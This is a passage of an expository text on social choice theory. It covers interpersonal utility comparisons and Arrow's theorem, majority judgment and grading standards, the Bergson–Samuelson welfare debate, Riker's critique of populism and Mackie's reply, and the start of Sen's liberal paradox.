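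Suppose *x* gives person 1 a utility of 10 and person 2 a utility of 1, while *y* gives them 4 and 3. A utilitarian adds up the utilities and prefers *x*, by 11 to 7. The worst-off rule, or maximin, compares the lowest utility in each state and ranks *y* higher, by 3 to 1. The changes in the table below all preserve each person's ranking of *x* and *y*, but most of them alter at least one of these verdicts.

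| | *x* gives | *y* gives | Higher sum | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 and 1 | 4 and 3 | *x* | *y* |
| Multiply person 2's numbers by 10 | 10 and 10 | 4 and 30 | *y* | *x* |
| Replace 10 with 5 on both people's scales | 5 and 1 | 4 and 3 | *y* | *y* |
| Add 20 to person 2's numbers | 10 and 21 | 4 and 23 | *x* | *x* |
| Double all the numbers, then add 5 | 25 and 7 | 13 and 11 | *x* | *y* |

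Arrow assumed that utilities are ordinal and not comparable between people. Under these assumptions, changing one person's numbers doesn't affect the social ranking as long as they stay in the same order. The numbers convey only orderings, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

### Why strength of preference is not enough

Cardinal utilities measure how strongly each person feels, so the relative sizes of one person's gains are meaningful. For example, a move from *z* to *y* may matter twice as much to Ann as a move from *y* to *x*. The harmless changes then have the form *aᵢUᵢ* + *bᵢ*, where *aᵢ* is positive and both constants may differ from person to person. Multiplying person 2's numbers by 10 is such a change, and it reverses both verdicts in the example, so cardinality alone does not make either the sum or the worst-off rule acceptable.

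Sen's Theorem 8\*2 states that, with three or more alternatives, cardinal utilities that cannot be compared between people lead to the same impossibility as orderings.

To see why, suppose person 1 assigns 10 to *x* and 4 to *y* in one profile, and 61 and 1 in another. Multiplying the first two numbers by 10 and subtracting 39 gives the second two. A similar change of scale turns any pair of numbers into any other pair in the same order, and the change can be different for each person. By invariance and independence, if each person ranks *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles, society must also rank them the same way in both. The rule can therefore use only people's rankings of each pair, so Arrow's theorem applies to it.

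Peitler and Schlag's rules escape this result only because they weaken Arrow's requirements and let other alternatives set each person's scale.

### What comparisons between people make possible

Suppose an observer can compare levels of utility, and so can say that Ann in one state is worse off than Ben in another. A rule's ranking must then stay the same when the same increasing transformation is applied to everyone's utilities. The third row of the table shows that the sum still fails this test, because it depends on how far apart the levels are. The worst-off rule passes, since the lowest number stays lowest. It also satisfies the rest of Arrow's conditions: it always produces an ordering, it uses only the utilities in the two states being compared, and it ranks *x* above *y* if everyone is better off in *x*. Nobody is a dictator, because no one person is always the worst off.

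The worst-off rule treats two states as equal if the worst-off person fares the same in both, even if everyone else does much better in one. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. Leximin satisfies strong Pareto, which requires society to prefer *x* to *y* if nobody is worse off in *x* and somebody is better off. The philosopher John Rawls endorsed a principle of this form in 1971, but he compared people's shares of "primary goods" (all-purpose resources) rather than their welfare.

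An observer may instead be able to compare gains and losses, for example by judging that person 1 would gain three times as much from *x* as person 2 would lose. The harmless changes are then *aUᵢ* + *bᵢ*, where everyone has the same multiplier *a* but each person can have a different constant *bᵢ*. Adding 20 to person 2's numbers raises both totals by 20, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same, but it can change who is worst off (see the fourth row).

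Under full comparability, both levels and gains of utility can be compared between people. Only changes of the form *aUᵢ* + *b*, with the same constants for everyone, preserve these comparisons. Arrow's theorem no longer rules out the utilitarian sum or the worst-off rule, and society has to choose between them on ethical grounds.

Another kind of information avoids the impossibility. In 2001 Christian List considered the case where an observer knows only whether each person is above or below a fixed zero point, such as a poverty line. Society can then prefer whichever state has fewer people below the line, and let one particular person's preference break ties. That person is not a dictator, because their preference decides only when the counts are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this head-count rule as less compelling than the utilitarian and worst-off rules. The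 rule ignores how far below the line anyone is.

Some ethical views need more than full comparability. Prioritarians give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is, for example by adding up the square roots of utilities. In the original example, the totals are about 4.16 for *x* and 3.73 for *y*, so *x* wins. If we subtract 1 from every utility, *x* gives 9 and 0, *y* gives 3 and 2, and *y* wins by about 3.15 to 3. A prioritarian must therefore have a reason for where to put the zero.

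### What singles out each rule

In the 1970s several economists looked for conditions that only one rule would satisfy. Their theorems assume an unrestricted domain, a social ordering, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, which here means that it makes no difference who has which utility. Together, an unrestricted domain, independence and strong Pareto imply that the ranking of states depends only on people's utilities in them, so if two states exchanged utilities, they would also exchange places in the ranking.

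Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if gains are comparable and levels are not, utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies these conditions. To illustrate this with the original two-person example, let *z* be a state that gives the two people 4 and 7, the same total as *x*.

1. Subtract 4 from person 1's numbers and 1 from person 2's. These changes are harmless, and *x* now gives 6 and 0 while *z* gives 0 and 6.
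2. The two states offer the same utilities to different people, so by anonymity society must rank them as equal.
3. Person 1 is equally well off in *z* and *y*, and person 2 is better off in *z*. By strong Pareto, society prefers *z* to *y*.
4. Since *x* is as good as *z*, society also prefers *x* to *y*, as the utilitarian does.

The first step assumes that utility levels have no meaning. Anyone who thinks it matters that person 2 has the lower utility in *x* will reject that step, so egalitarians will not find the theorem persuasive.

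Peter Hammond's 1976 result leads to leximin. Hammond added an equity condition for cases where two people's preferences conflict and everyone else is indifferent. If one of the two is worse off than the other in both states, society must rank the state that this person prefers at least as high as the other state. In the example, person 2 is worse off in both states and prefers *y*, so *y* must be at least as good as *x*. A state that gives 3.5 and 2 must also be at least as good as *x*, and *y* is better than that state for both people, so society must strictly prefer *y* to *x*.

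Hammond's condition takes no account of how much each person gains or loses. If *x* gave person 1 a million instead of 10, society would still have to choose *y* to give person 2 two extra units. This condition already contains most of the priority that leximin gives to the worst off.

Robert Deschamps and Gevers used much milder assumptions in 1978. They assumed full comparability and required that a person who will be best off whichever alternative is chosen not always get their way. They also required separability, which means that people who are indifferent among all the alternatives do not affect the ranking. Together with the shared conditions, these assumptions allow only leximin and rules that follow the utilitarian sum except perhaps when totals are tied.

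Maskin proved in the same year that requiring continuity then rules out leximin and leaves utilitarianism. Leximin is not continuous, because a tiny change in utility can reverse its ranking. Suppose one state gives 1 and 10, and another gives 1 and 4. Leximin ranks the first higher, but if the worst-off person there loses a thousandth of a unit, it ranks the second higher. A defender of leximin may accept this jump as a consequence of putting the worst off first.

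### Whether the comparisons mean anything

All these rules require comparisons between people that many economists once considered unscientific. The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938 that "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen traces this view to logical positivism, a philosophical movement that required factual claims to be testable. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. In his view, measuring the strength of each preference would not help, because nothing could determine how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's.

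In 1955 John Harsanyi answered the sceptics who doubted that different people's utilities could be compared. He observed that people constantly judge who would benefit more from something by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. He argued that if two people behave alike in every observable way, there is no reason to assume a hidden difference in their feelings. Where people do differ, he thought psychology could in principle explain how their upbringing and temperament affect their satisfaction. This is a good reply to the claim that such comparisons are meaningless, but it helps less with two very different people, because an observer may not know which differences in their behaviour reflect differences in feeling.

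Harsanyi also proved a theorem in support of utilitarianism. Suppose that each person and society rank risky prospects by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. Then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not determine the weights or show how to compare different people's utilities, and equal weights are meaningless unless those utilities are in a common unit.

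The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1986 that we could hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own. Sen uses this argument against rejecting such comparisons completely, and adds that they need not be precise. Few people would doubt, for example, that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost.

Sen called this intermediate position partial comparability. In the example, person 1 gains 6 from having *x* instead of *y*, and person 2 loses 2. The total favours *x* as long as one unit on person 2's scale is worth less than three on person 1's. An observer who knows only that it is worth between half a unit and two units can conclude that *x* is better. If the range ran from half a unit to four, the observer would have to leave the pair unranked, so such a rule may not produce a complete ordering.

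The difficulty of comparing people also depends on what one compares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are harder to justify for pleasure, which only the person concerned can experience, than for the satisfaction of desires. One could set each person's scale by their most and least preferred alternatives, but this gives people with expensive tastes a claim to more resources and may overlook the poverty of someone who has learned to want little. Comparing incomes or other resources doesn't require knowledge of people's minds, and such measures can replace utilities in Sen's framework.

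Adding up the utilities people report for themselves creates a different problem, because person 2 can change the result from *x* to *y* by multiplying all of their own numbers by 10.

### Ballots with grades

On a graded ballot, voters give each candidate a grade from a short list, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible. The grades are still ordinal, because nobody has to say how much better excellent is than good. But they contain information that a ranking does not. For example, two voters may rank two candidates in the same order, but one may grade them good and acceptable while the other grades them good and terrible.

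Suppose the three voters in Arrow's example of the cycle grade the policies.

| | Disarmament | Cold war | Hot war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | excellent | good | terrible |
| Voter 2 | terrible | excellent | poor |
| Voter 3 | acceptable | poor | good |
| Median grade | acceptable | good | poor |

A policy's median grade is the middle one when we arrange its grades from best to worst. Ranking the policies by their medians puts cold war first, disarmament second and hot war last, with no cycle.

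The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Arrow's conditions for grades, and median grading with an odd number of voters, at least three, satisfies all of them:

- **Unrestricted domain and social ordering:** every list of grades has a median, and the grades themselves come in a fixed order, so the result is always an ordering.
- **Weak Pareto:** suppose everyone grades *x* above *y*, and the median grade of *y* is good. A majority graded *y* good or better, so the same majority graded *x* better than good, and the median of *x* is higher.
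- **Independence:** the ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on the grades that voters give those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** suppose one voter calls *x* good and *y* poor, while all the others call *x* poor and *y* good. The median of *y* is then higher, so that voter does not get their way.

Median grading uses more information than Arrow allowed, so it does not refute his theorem. His original version of independence requires the social ranking to stay the same when voters change their grades but keep their rankings.

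Arrow later saw promise in such ballots. In a 2012 interview, he described a system in which voters sort candidates into three or four classes, and he said his theorem did not cover it. "This changes the nature of voting", he remarked. According to Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, the interviewer, from the Center for Election Science, brought up approval voting, in which voters approve or disapprove of each candidate. Arrow replied that it in effect implies more information. But a two-grade ballot conveys less than a ranking in one respect, because voters can't order the candidates within a grade.

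### The case for majority judgment

In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) developed median grading into a complete voting method called majority judgment. They distinguished grades from utilities, since a wine judge may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits. The method therefore requires the judges to mean the same thing by "good", but it does not require anyone to compare how much pleasure two judges feel.

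When the number of voters is even, majority judgment uses the lower of the two middle grades. If two candidates have the same median, the counter removes one copy of that grade from each list and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ. A jury in Paris used the method in 2015 to rank six students for doctoral fellowships, as Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, report. Two of the students had these grades from the six jurors:

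| | Excellent | Very good | Good | Passable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Student C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

B and C both have a median of "very good", and removing one "very good" from each leaves their medians equal. Removing a second leaves B's median at "very good" but lowers C's to "good", so B ranks higher.

One argument for medians is that they limit the effect of exaggeration. If a group averages numerical grades, every voter can usually raise or lower the result by exaggerating. With medians, a voter who has graded a candidate above the median can't raise it by giving a higher grade. A voter who wants each candidate's final grade to be as close as possible to the one they think is right can do no better than grade honestly.

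Voters who care mainly about who wins can still gain by lying. In the example of the three policies, voter 1 prefers disarmament, but cold war is ahead. If voter 1 lowers the grade for cold war from good to poor, its median grade also drops to poor, and disarmament wins. Balinski and Laraki proved that no grading method of the kind they studied prevents this completely. Under majority judgment, voter 1 can pull cold war down but can't also push disarmament up, whereas under averaging a voter can often do both.

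They also held that the result should not depend on the particular labels, so translating everybody's grades into other labels in the same order, such as from words to letters, should not matter. Among continuous methods that treat all judges alike and grade each candidate separately, only those that always pick the grade at a fixed position in the ordered list of grades, such as the lowest or the middle one, give equivalent results after every such translation. Median grading and the worst-off rule are therefore closely related, since both use a single position in the list and need only comparable levels.

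Critics often object that majority judgment may reject a candidate whom most voters prefer. In the table of policies, voters 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to cold war, yet cold war has the higher median. Balinski and Laraki reply that majority rule can itself go wrong, even with only two candidates. The following grades illustrate their point.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | good | acceptable | poor |
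| Candidate B | acceptable | poor | excellent |

Two of the three voters prefer A, so majority rule elects A. But majority judgment elects B, because B's grades of excellent, acceptable and poor are better as a set than A's grades of good, acceptable and poor. The two methods agree when voters are polarised, meaning that the higher a voter grades one candidate, the lower that voter grades the other. Balinski and Laraki think majority rule makes most sense in this case.

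Their reply depends on treating the three voters' grades as comparable. If voter 3 calls every tolerable candidate excellent, B's apparent advantage disappears.

### When people grade by different standards

Morreau's *Grading in Groups* (2016) examines what happens when nobody knows how strictly each person grades. In one example, Jack and Jill apply for a job, and the employer sees only their letter grades from two tests. Mr. Easy gives a B for scores as low as 60%, while Ms. Measly requires at least 85% for a B and may give a D for anything up to 65%.

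| | Mr. Easy's test | Ms. Measly's test |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, a B | 88%, a B |
| Jill | 89%, a B | 64%, a D |

Jack has the better grades, so the employer will probably choose him. But Jill's average score is 76.5% and Jack's is 75.5%, and the two examiners would put her ahead if they compared their scores.

Morreau calls a grading rule sound if its verdicts always agree with the group's underlying judgement of merit, whatever that judgement might be, given the grades and what is known about people's standards. He proved that if nothing is known about those standards, no sound rule satisfies the restated versions of Arrow's other conditions for three or more items. The proof assumes that the group's underlying judgement satisfies independence, and it goes roughly as follows:

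1. One examiner might give two essays an A and a B, and another might give the same essays an A and an F. Both could think that the first essay deserves 80% and the second 70%, and differ only in where they draw the lines.
2. More generally, if any standards are possible, two sets of grades that put the items in the same order are compatible with exactly the same judgements of merit.
3. A sound rule must therefore give the same verdict for both sets of grades, so it can respond only to rankings.
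4. Arrow's theorem then applies.

Morreau points out that his theorem resembles Theorem 8\*2. Just as cardinal utilities are useless without a common scale between people, grades are useless without common standards. Balinski and Laraki had already proved a related impossibility for judges who lack a common language of grades. Median grading still satisfies the restated conditions in such cases, but by Morreau's theorem, its verdicts do not reliably reflect what the voters think of the candidates.

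In the example of the three policies, disarmament wins whether voter 1 is a strict grader who honestly considers cold war poor or lowers its grade for strategic reasons. An official who counts the ballots can't distinguish these two cases from each other or from a real difference of opinion about cold war.

Total ignorance of people's standards is an extreme assumption. If all the graders share known standards, a sound rule can exist, and Morreau gives an example with two graders. Committees can move towards shared standards by discussing sample cases and agreeing on definitions. Balinski and Laraki expect debates and press coverage to give voters a similar common understanding. Morreau doubts that this would work in a large and diverse electorate, where nobody can train the voters or correct their ballots afterwards. But he allows that strict and lenient graders might cancel each other out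 when there are many of them.

Differences in examiners' standards can even be useful. A lenient examiner might give a B to two essays worth 62% and 70%, while a stricter one might give them different grades. Morreau's *Supergrading* introduces a method that uses these differences and can combine grades from people who use entirely different scales.

Grades may also help scientists choose between theories. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem 2026) proposes that scientists grade each theory on criteria such as simplicity and fit with the data, then combine the grades by majority judgment, first for each scientist and then for the group. This avoids the impossibility that Okasha feared, but it requires a common standard across criteria, so that a scientist can say whether a theory's simplicity is as good as its fit.

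## What the theorem shows about welfare economics and democracy

In 1950 Arrow concluded that without interpersonal comparisons of utility, every satisfactory method of deriving social preferences from a wide range of individual tastes is either imposed or dictatorial. By "satisfactory" he meant that the method produces a social ordering and doesn't count people's wishes against them. He left independence out of this summary because he treated it as part of the ban on comparisons. Independence stops a rule from comparing two people by how they rank other social states.

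### Arrow's verdict on welfare economics

Many economists of the 1940s studied only Pareto-optimal states, in which no change can help one person without hurting another. They usually assumed that people care only about their own consumption. Arrow called this work "pointless" under that assumption, because its only purpose was to prepare for a choice among the optimal states, and no satisfactory social welfare function could make that choice if there was more than one good. But he added that if further limits on people's preferences made such a function possible, the best state would still be Pareto-optimal, so the earlier work could narrow the search.

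This is why Arrow thought people had to share some social norms. In his view, markets could not put such norms into effect, because each buyer and seller acts alone.

He also considered whether agreement about fairness would be enough. In 1948 European demand was raising American food prices and shifting income to farmers. The economists D. Gale Johnson and Franco Modigliani proposed taxing food and paying every consumer an equal subsidy. If the supply of food is fixed, farmers bear the whole tax, so the scheme returns income to consumers without reducing economic efficiency.

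Arrow thought such proposals assumed everyone agreed that every Pareto improvement is good and that some distributions of welfare are better than others. But the right division of goods also depends on people's tastes, which can vary. The shared ethics therefore works as a rule that assigns a social ordering to each profile of tastes, as Bergson's function does. This rule has the same mathematical form as Arrow's own social welfare function, so he concluded that it could not meet his conditions for every profile of tastes. He admitted that independence was "perhaps more doubtful" for tastes than for values, but defended it with the example of the society that loses its wine.

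### Does welfare economics need more than one profile?

The economist Ian Little replied in 1952 that if people's tastes changed, we would expect a new social ordering but have no reason to require it to resemble the old one in any particular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his phrase for this, "a new world and a new order". Independence does require the new ordering to resemble the old one.

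Bergson also denied that the theorem applied to welfare economics, and Samuelson argued this most forcefully. Three people can rank three alternatives in 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 ways. Samuelson wrote in 1967 that Bergson needed only one of these profiles, and that any one would do.

Bergson's function takes the form *E* = *W*(*U₁*, …, *Uₙ*), where *E* is social welfare. The utilities *Uᵢ* are ordinal, so if we replace them with other numbers in the same order, we must change *W* to compensate. For example, suppose utilities are positive and social welfare is *U₁* + *U₂*. If we replace person 2's utilities with their squares, *V₂*, social welfare becomes *U₁* + √*V₂*, and the ranking of social states stays the same. The function therefore depends only on people's orderings and on the economist's ethical view about distribution.

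In 1977 Sen used Samuelson's own words to argue that if the profile could be any one, Bergson's method must be able to produce an ordering for every profile, which amounts to an unrestricted domain. Samuelson's real objection was to any condition that connects the orderings for different profiles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, agree with Sen that the number of profiles was never the real issue. The dispute was about independence, and Arrow's theorem does not apply to a rule that violates that condition.

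### The single-profile theorems

Parks (1976), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, tried to answer Samuelson by proving a version of Arrow's theorem for a single fixed profile. Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently published another that year. Both theorems replace independence, which has no force when nobody's preferences change, with neutrality. Neutrality requires that if each person ranks *x* against *y* the same way as *z* against *w*, society must do so too. Both theorems assume neutrality, whereas proofs of Arrow's theorem derive it from his conditions.

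In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Feldman and Serrano (2008) give a short proof for two people that assumes strong Pareto. Person 1 ranks the alternatives *x*, *y*, *z* and person 2 ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*, the same rankings used at the end of Arrow's original proof.

1. Both people prefer *x* to *y*, so society does too.
2. If society prefers *x* to *z*, person 1 has won a disagreement. By neutrality, person 1 wins every disagreement. By strong Pareto, person 1 also gets their way when person 2 agrees or is indifferent, and is therefore a dictator.
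3. If society prefers *z* to *x*, the same argument makes person 2 a dictator.
4. If society ranks *x* and *z* as tied, it must prefer *z* to *y*, because it prefers *x* to *y*. Person 2 has then won a disagreement with person 1, and is again a dictator.

Parks concluded that a Bergson function must either make interpersonal comparisons or be dictatorial. But the result also depends on how varied people's actual preferences are. Feldman and Serrano give an example with three people and four alternatives:

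| | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Person 1 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
| Person 2 | *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* |
| Person 3 | *a*, *c*, *d*, *b* |

Majority voting ranks these alternatives *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*. It satisfies neutrality and Pareto and has no dictator. If person 3 swaps *a* and *b*, the majority prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Parks guaranteed enough variety by assuming at least 3ⁿ alternatives for *n* people, or 27 for three people. Feldman and Serrano need far fewer, but they use a stronger form of neutrality for more than two people.

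### Transfers between rich and poor

Neutrality has unwelcome consequences when society decides who gets what. Suppose Peter and Paul divide 100 units of one good, and each wants as much as possible for himself.

| | Before the transfer | After Peter gives Paul 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Peter is rich | Peter 90, Paul 10 | Peter 80, Paul 20 |
| Paul is rich | Peter 20, Paul 80 | Peter 10, Paul 90 |

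Peter opposes a transfer from him to Paul whether he is rich or poor, and Paul favours it in both cases. By neutrality, if the transfer is an improvement when Peter is rich, it must also be an improvement when he is poor. Samuelson made this objection in 1977 with the example of a box of 100 chocolates. If it is better to take one chocolate from a person who has them all and give it to a person who has none, it must also be better to give the second person the whole box. He wrote that one need not be "a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

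Feldman and Serrano reply that society could avoid this result by treating all divisions of the chocolates as equally good. This works only if society must hand out every chocolate. Otherwise, giving one person all 100 would tie with giving each person 50, and also with giving each person 49. The last two would then tie with each other, even though both people prefer 50.

They also point out that majority voting satisfies neutrality, so we should not dismiss the condition lightly. But neutrality can be a mistake in voting too. The economist Robert Pollak observed in 1979 that, under neutrality, if a group of jurors can elect Smith as foreman when all the others are opposed, the same group can convict the defendant when all the others are opposed. A jury may reasonably want a higher threshold for convicting a defendant than for electing a foreman.

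Kemp and Ng at first presented neutrality as reasonable. After Samuelson's reply, they said only that it expressed the idea that nothing but individual orderings should count. Fleurbaey and Mongin showed that neutrality does not follow from this idea, even when combined with the Pareto principle. Their counterexample is a rule that has no dictator and uses only people's orderings of bundles of goods, without comparing utilities.

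The rule measures what each person has by the fraction of society's whole stock that they would find exactly as good. It ranks one division above another if the lowest of these fractions is higher. Suppose Ann and Ben share 10 loaves of bread and 10 bottles of wine, and Ann values a loaf and a bottle equally. In division *x* she has 6 loaves and 2 bottles, and in division *y* she has 7 loaves and 4 bottles. Ben has the rest in both.

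| | Ann's fraction | Ben's, if he values a bottle as much as two loaves | Ben's, if he values a loaf as much as three bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 40% | 67% | 50% |
| *y* | 55% | 50% | 37.5% |

Ann's 8 items in *x*, for example, are as good to her as 4 loaves and 4 bottles, which is 40% of the stock. If Ben prefers wine, society chooses *y*, because the lowest fraction is 50% there and 40% in *x*. If he prefers bread, society chooses *x*, because the lowest fraction is 40% there and 37.5% in *y*. Ann prefers *y* and Ben prefers *x* in both cases, but society's choice changes, so the rule violates independence. Each of them gets their preferred option in one case, so neither is a dictator.

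Parks's choice between dictatorship and comparisons of utility therefore leaves out a third option, comparing people's shares of goods using their own preferences. The economist David Mayston had already argued in 1974 that welfare economics suffered from too many consistent rules, not too few. But the rule for Ann and Ben still needs an ethical defence, both for measuring people's positions against this particular stock of goods and for giving priority to the lowest fraction. Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that Bergson and Samuelson were no help with such choices. Bergson and Samuelson left their function so general that it could express any ethical opinion, which made it useless for policy.

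Arrow came to accept much of the economists' case. In 1967 he wrote that independence was stricter than desirable, because information about preferences for unavailable alternatives often exists and might help in comparing people. In 1983 he agreed that Bergson functions without a dictator exist.

Fleurbaey and Mongin date what many economists saw as the death of welfare economics to the late 1970s. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that economists who regarded the theorem as a disturbing paradox came to see theoretical work on social welfare as a dead end. He blames the influence of logical positivism for both Arrow's use of the independence condition and this reading of the result. If he is right, welfare economics declined because of an interpretation that the theorem did not require.

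### Riker's case against a popular will

Samuelson thought Arrow's theorem belonged to "mathematical politics", where he found its conditions plausible. The political scientist William Riker drew a much more pessimistic conclusion about politics in his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*, arguing that elections can't reveal a will of the people. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he defined populism as the claims that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law.

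*Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) distinguishes two arguments in Riker's book. The first uses Arrow's theorem to deny that a general will exists. Part of Riker's case is that reasonable voting methods can produce different results from the same ballots. Suppose four voters rank three candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, three rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, and two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*.

| Method | Result | Winner |
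|---|---|---|
| Plurality rule | *a* 4, *c* 3, *b* 2 | *a* |
| Runoff between the top two | *c* 5, *a* 4 | *c* |
| Borda count, with 3, 2 and 1 points | *b* 20, *a* 17, *c* 17 | *b* |

The winner depends on the counting method as well as on what the voters want. Arrow's theorem shows that no method satisfies all his conditions, so Riker thought the choice of method would always be partly arbitrary.

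His second argument applies even after society has chosen a method. Voters can misstate their preferences or trade votes, and leaders can control which proposals come up. Observers often can't tell when this has happened. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* quotes Riker as calling manipulated outcomes meaningless, and all others meaningless too because nobody can distinguish them from manipulated ones.

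He still supported democracy, but for a more modest reason. Under what he called liberalism, elections let voters remove officials, and nobody has to treat the result as the people's will. He described this power as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

### The premises Riker added

The nine ballots show that voting methods can disagree, but they do not illustrate Arrow's impossibility. A majority prefers *b* to *a* by 5 to 4, *b* to *c* by 6 to 3, and *c* to *a* by 5 to 4. The majority's ranking is therefore *b*, *c*, *a*, with no cycle. Nobody puts *b* last, so the profile is single-peaked with *b* in the middle. A supporter of majority rule can say that the voters collectively prefer *b* and that plurality rule and the runoff elect the wrong candidate. Arrow's theorem implies that this answer will not be available for every set of ballots, but not that it is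 wrong for these nine.

To conclude from the theorem that there is no popular will, Riker had to assume that such a will must be a complete social ordering, derived from individual rankings by a rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions. Anyone who allows intransitive ties, gives up independence or uses graded ballots rejects part of this assumption. Riker's claim that the results of actual elections are meaningless also assumes that failures at some possible profiles, or the possibility of undetected manipulation, discredit results everywhere else.

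The theorem also does not support dictatorship. Dictatorship violates one of Arrow's conditions, any voting method without a dictator must violate another, and the theorem does not establish which violation is worse.

### Are cycles a real problem?

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie attacked the factual side of Riker's case. He thought the main intellectual trend in American political science was to regard democracy as "chaotic, arbitrary, meaningless, and impossible", and he traced this view to Arrow's theorem and Riker's use of it. Mackie notes elsewhere that far from all social choice theorists accept this view.

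One of Riker's cases was a 1956 bill in the House of Representatives to provide federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker inferred a cycle in which a majority preferred the original bill to no bill, the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended bill. But the House never voted between the original bill and no bill, so that part of the cycle depends on Riker's assumptions about members' preferences. Mackie objected that, on Riker's account, some members behaved irrationally.

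Riker also blamed the American Civil War on politicians who manipulated the dimensions of political conflict by making slavery a central issue. Mackie re-examined this argument and every other serious example of cycling and instability. He concluded that almost all the factual claims were wrong and that none of the cases should trouble a supporter of democracy. Later election data support his view that cycles are rare.

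Dowding considers Mackie's book powerful on the history but less convincing about why Riker was wrong in theory. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, goes further and argues that the rarity of cycles does not answer Riker. Ingham understands populism as a principle about what makes laws legitimate, and such a principle should apply whatever people prefer, including to combinations of preferences that may never occur.

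This is a good objection to the claim that every possible electorate has a will that its laws must express. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a particular election revealed what most voters wanted. If one candidate beats every other by a majority, that is still true even if different voters with different preferences would produce a cycle.

### Votes as judgements

In 1986, Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn offered another answer, suggesting that a vote may express a judgement about what is good for everyone instead of what the voter wants. On this view, the popular will is a correct answer that exists before the election, and the result is evidence about it. The result can be mistaken, as a jury's verdict can, without being meaningless.

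Condorcet proved a theorem that supports this view. Suppose there are two options, one of them is correct, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. A single voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, larger groups do worse. The theorem also doesn't apply when voters all rely on the same misleading source, because their choices are not independent.

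This approach treats the nine ballots as imperfect evidence about which candidate is best. The right counting method is then the one that gives the best inference from them, which depends on the kinds of mistakes voters tend to make. The approach helps only where there is a correct answer to find, so it does not settle a dispute between people who simply want different things.

Coleman and Ferejohn also argued that Riker's scepticism threatens his own liberalism. Elections can restrain officials only if voters are more likely to remove those who govern badly. If election results carry no information about what voters think, officials have little reason to expect that governing well will help them stay in office.

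### Governing without a perfect rule

Arrow's theorem has influenced lawyers as well as political scientists. Patty and Penn (2015), in *Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, note that the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky used it in a *Harvard Law Review* foreword to question whether legislatures reflect the views of a majority. They also describe writers, including Mackie, who try to evade the theorem by calling it empirically irrelevant or based on mistaken assumptions.

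John Patty and Elizabeth Penn accept the theorem's importance but reject Riker's conclusion. In their 2014 book *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, they apply it to any attempt to combine conflicting goals, whether those of different voters or those of one official weighing cost against safety. No procedure can resolve all such conflicts while satisfying every reasonable condition. In their view, this is why democratic government needs institutions that give reasons for their decisions. A decision can be legitimate if those who make it can justify it by a principle they apply consistently, even when another principle would have supported a different choice.

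This proposal requires a further premise about legitimacy, which Arrow's theorem does not supply. It also requires officials to defend the choice of voting method. If they used the Borda count on the nine ballots, they would have to explain to the four voters who put *a* first why the winner was *b*, the first choice of only two.

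## Sen's liberal paradox

If a community settles everything by majority vote, the majority can decide the colour of one member's bedroom walls. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, took up the common objection that this makes majority rule illiberal. A liberal would say that if you want pink walls, and nothing else in society changes, you should have them, however many of your neighbours prefer white. Sen stated a very weak version of this idea as a condition on aggregation rules and proved that it conflicts with weak Pareto, a result economists call the liberal paradox.

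Under Arrow's conditions, any group that can settle one question can settle every other, so no one can be given control over only their own private decisions. This result depends on independence and the transitivity of strict preference. Sen's theorem assumes neither, so giving up either condition would not be enough to protect a private sphere.

### The theorem and its proof

Sen kept unrestricted domain and weak Pareto and added a condition called minimal liberalism. It requires that at least two people each settle the social ranking of at least one pair of alternatives. A person settles the ranking of *x* and *y* if society always prefers whichever of the two that person prefers.

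The theorem is that *no aggregation rule satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and minimal liberalism if the social preference must always be complete and acyclic*. Completeness and acyclicity require only that every finite set of alternatives have a best one. The social ranking of two alternatives may depend on anything in the profile.

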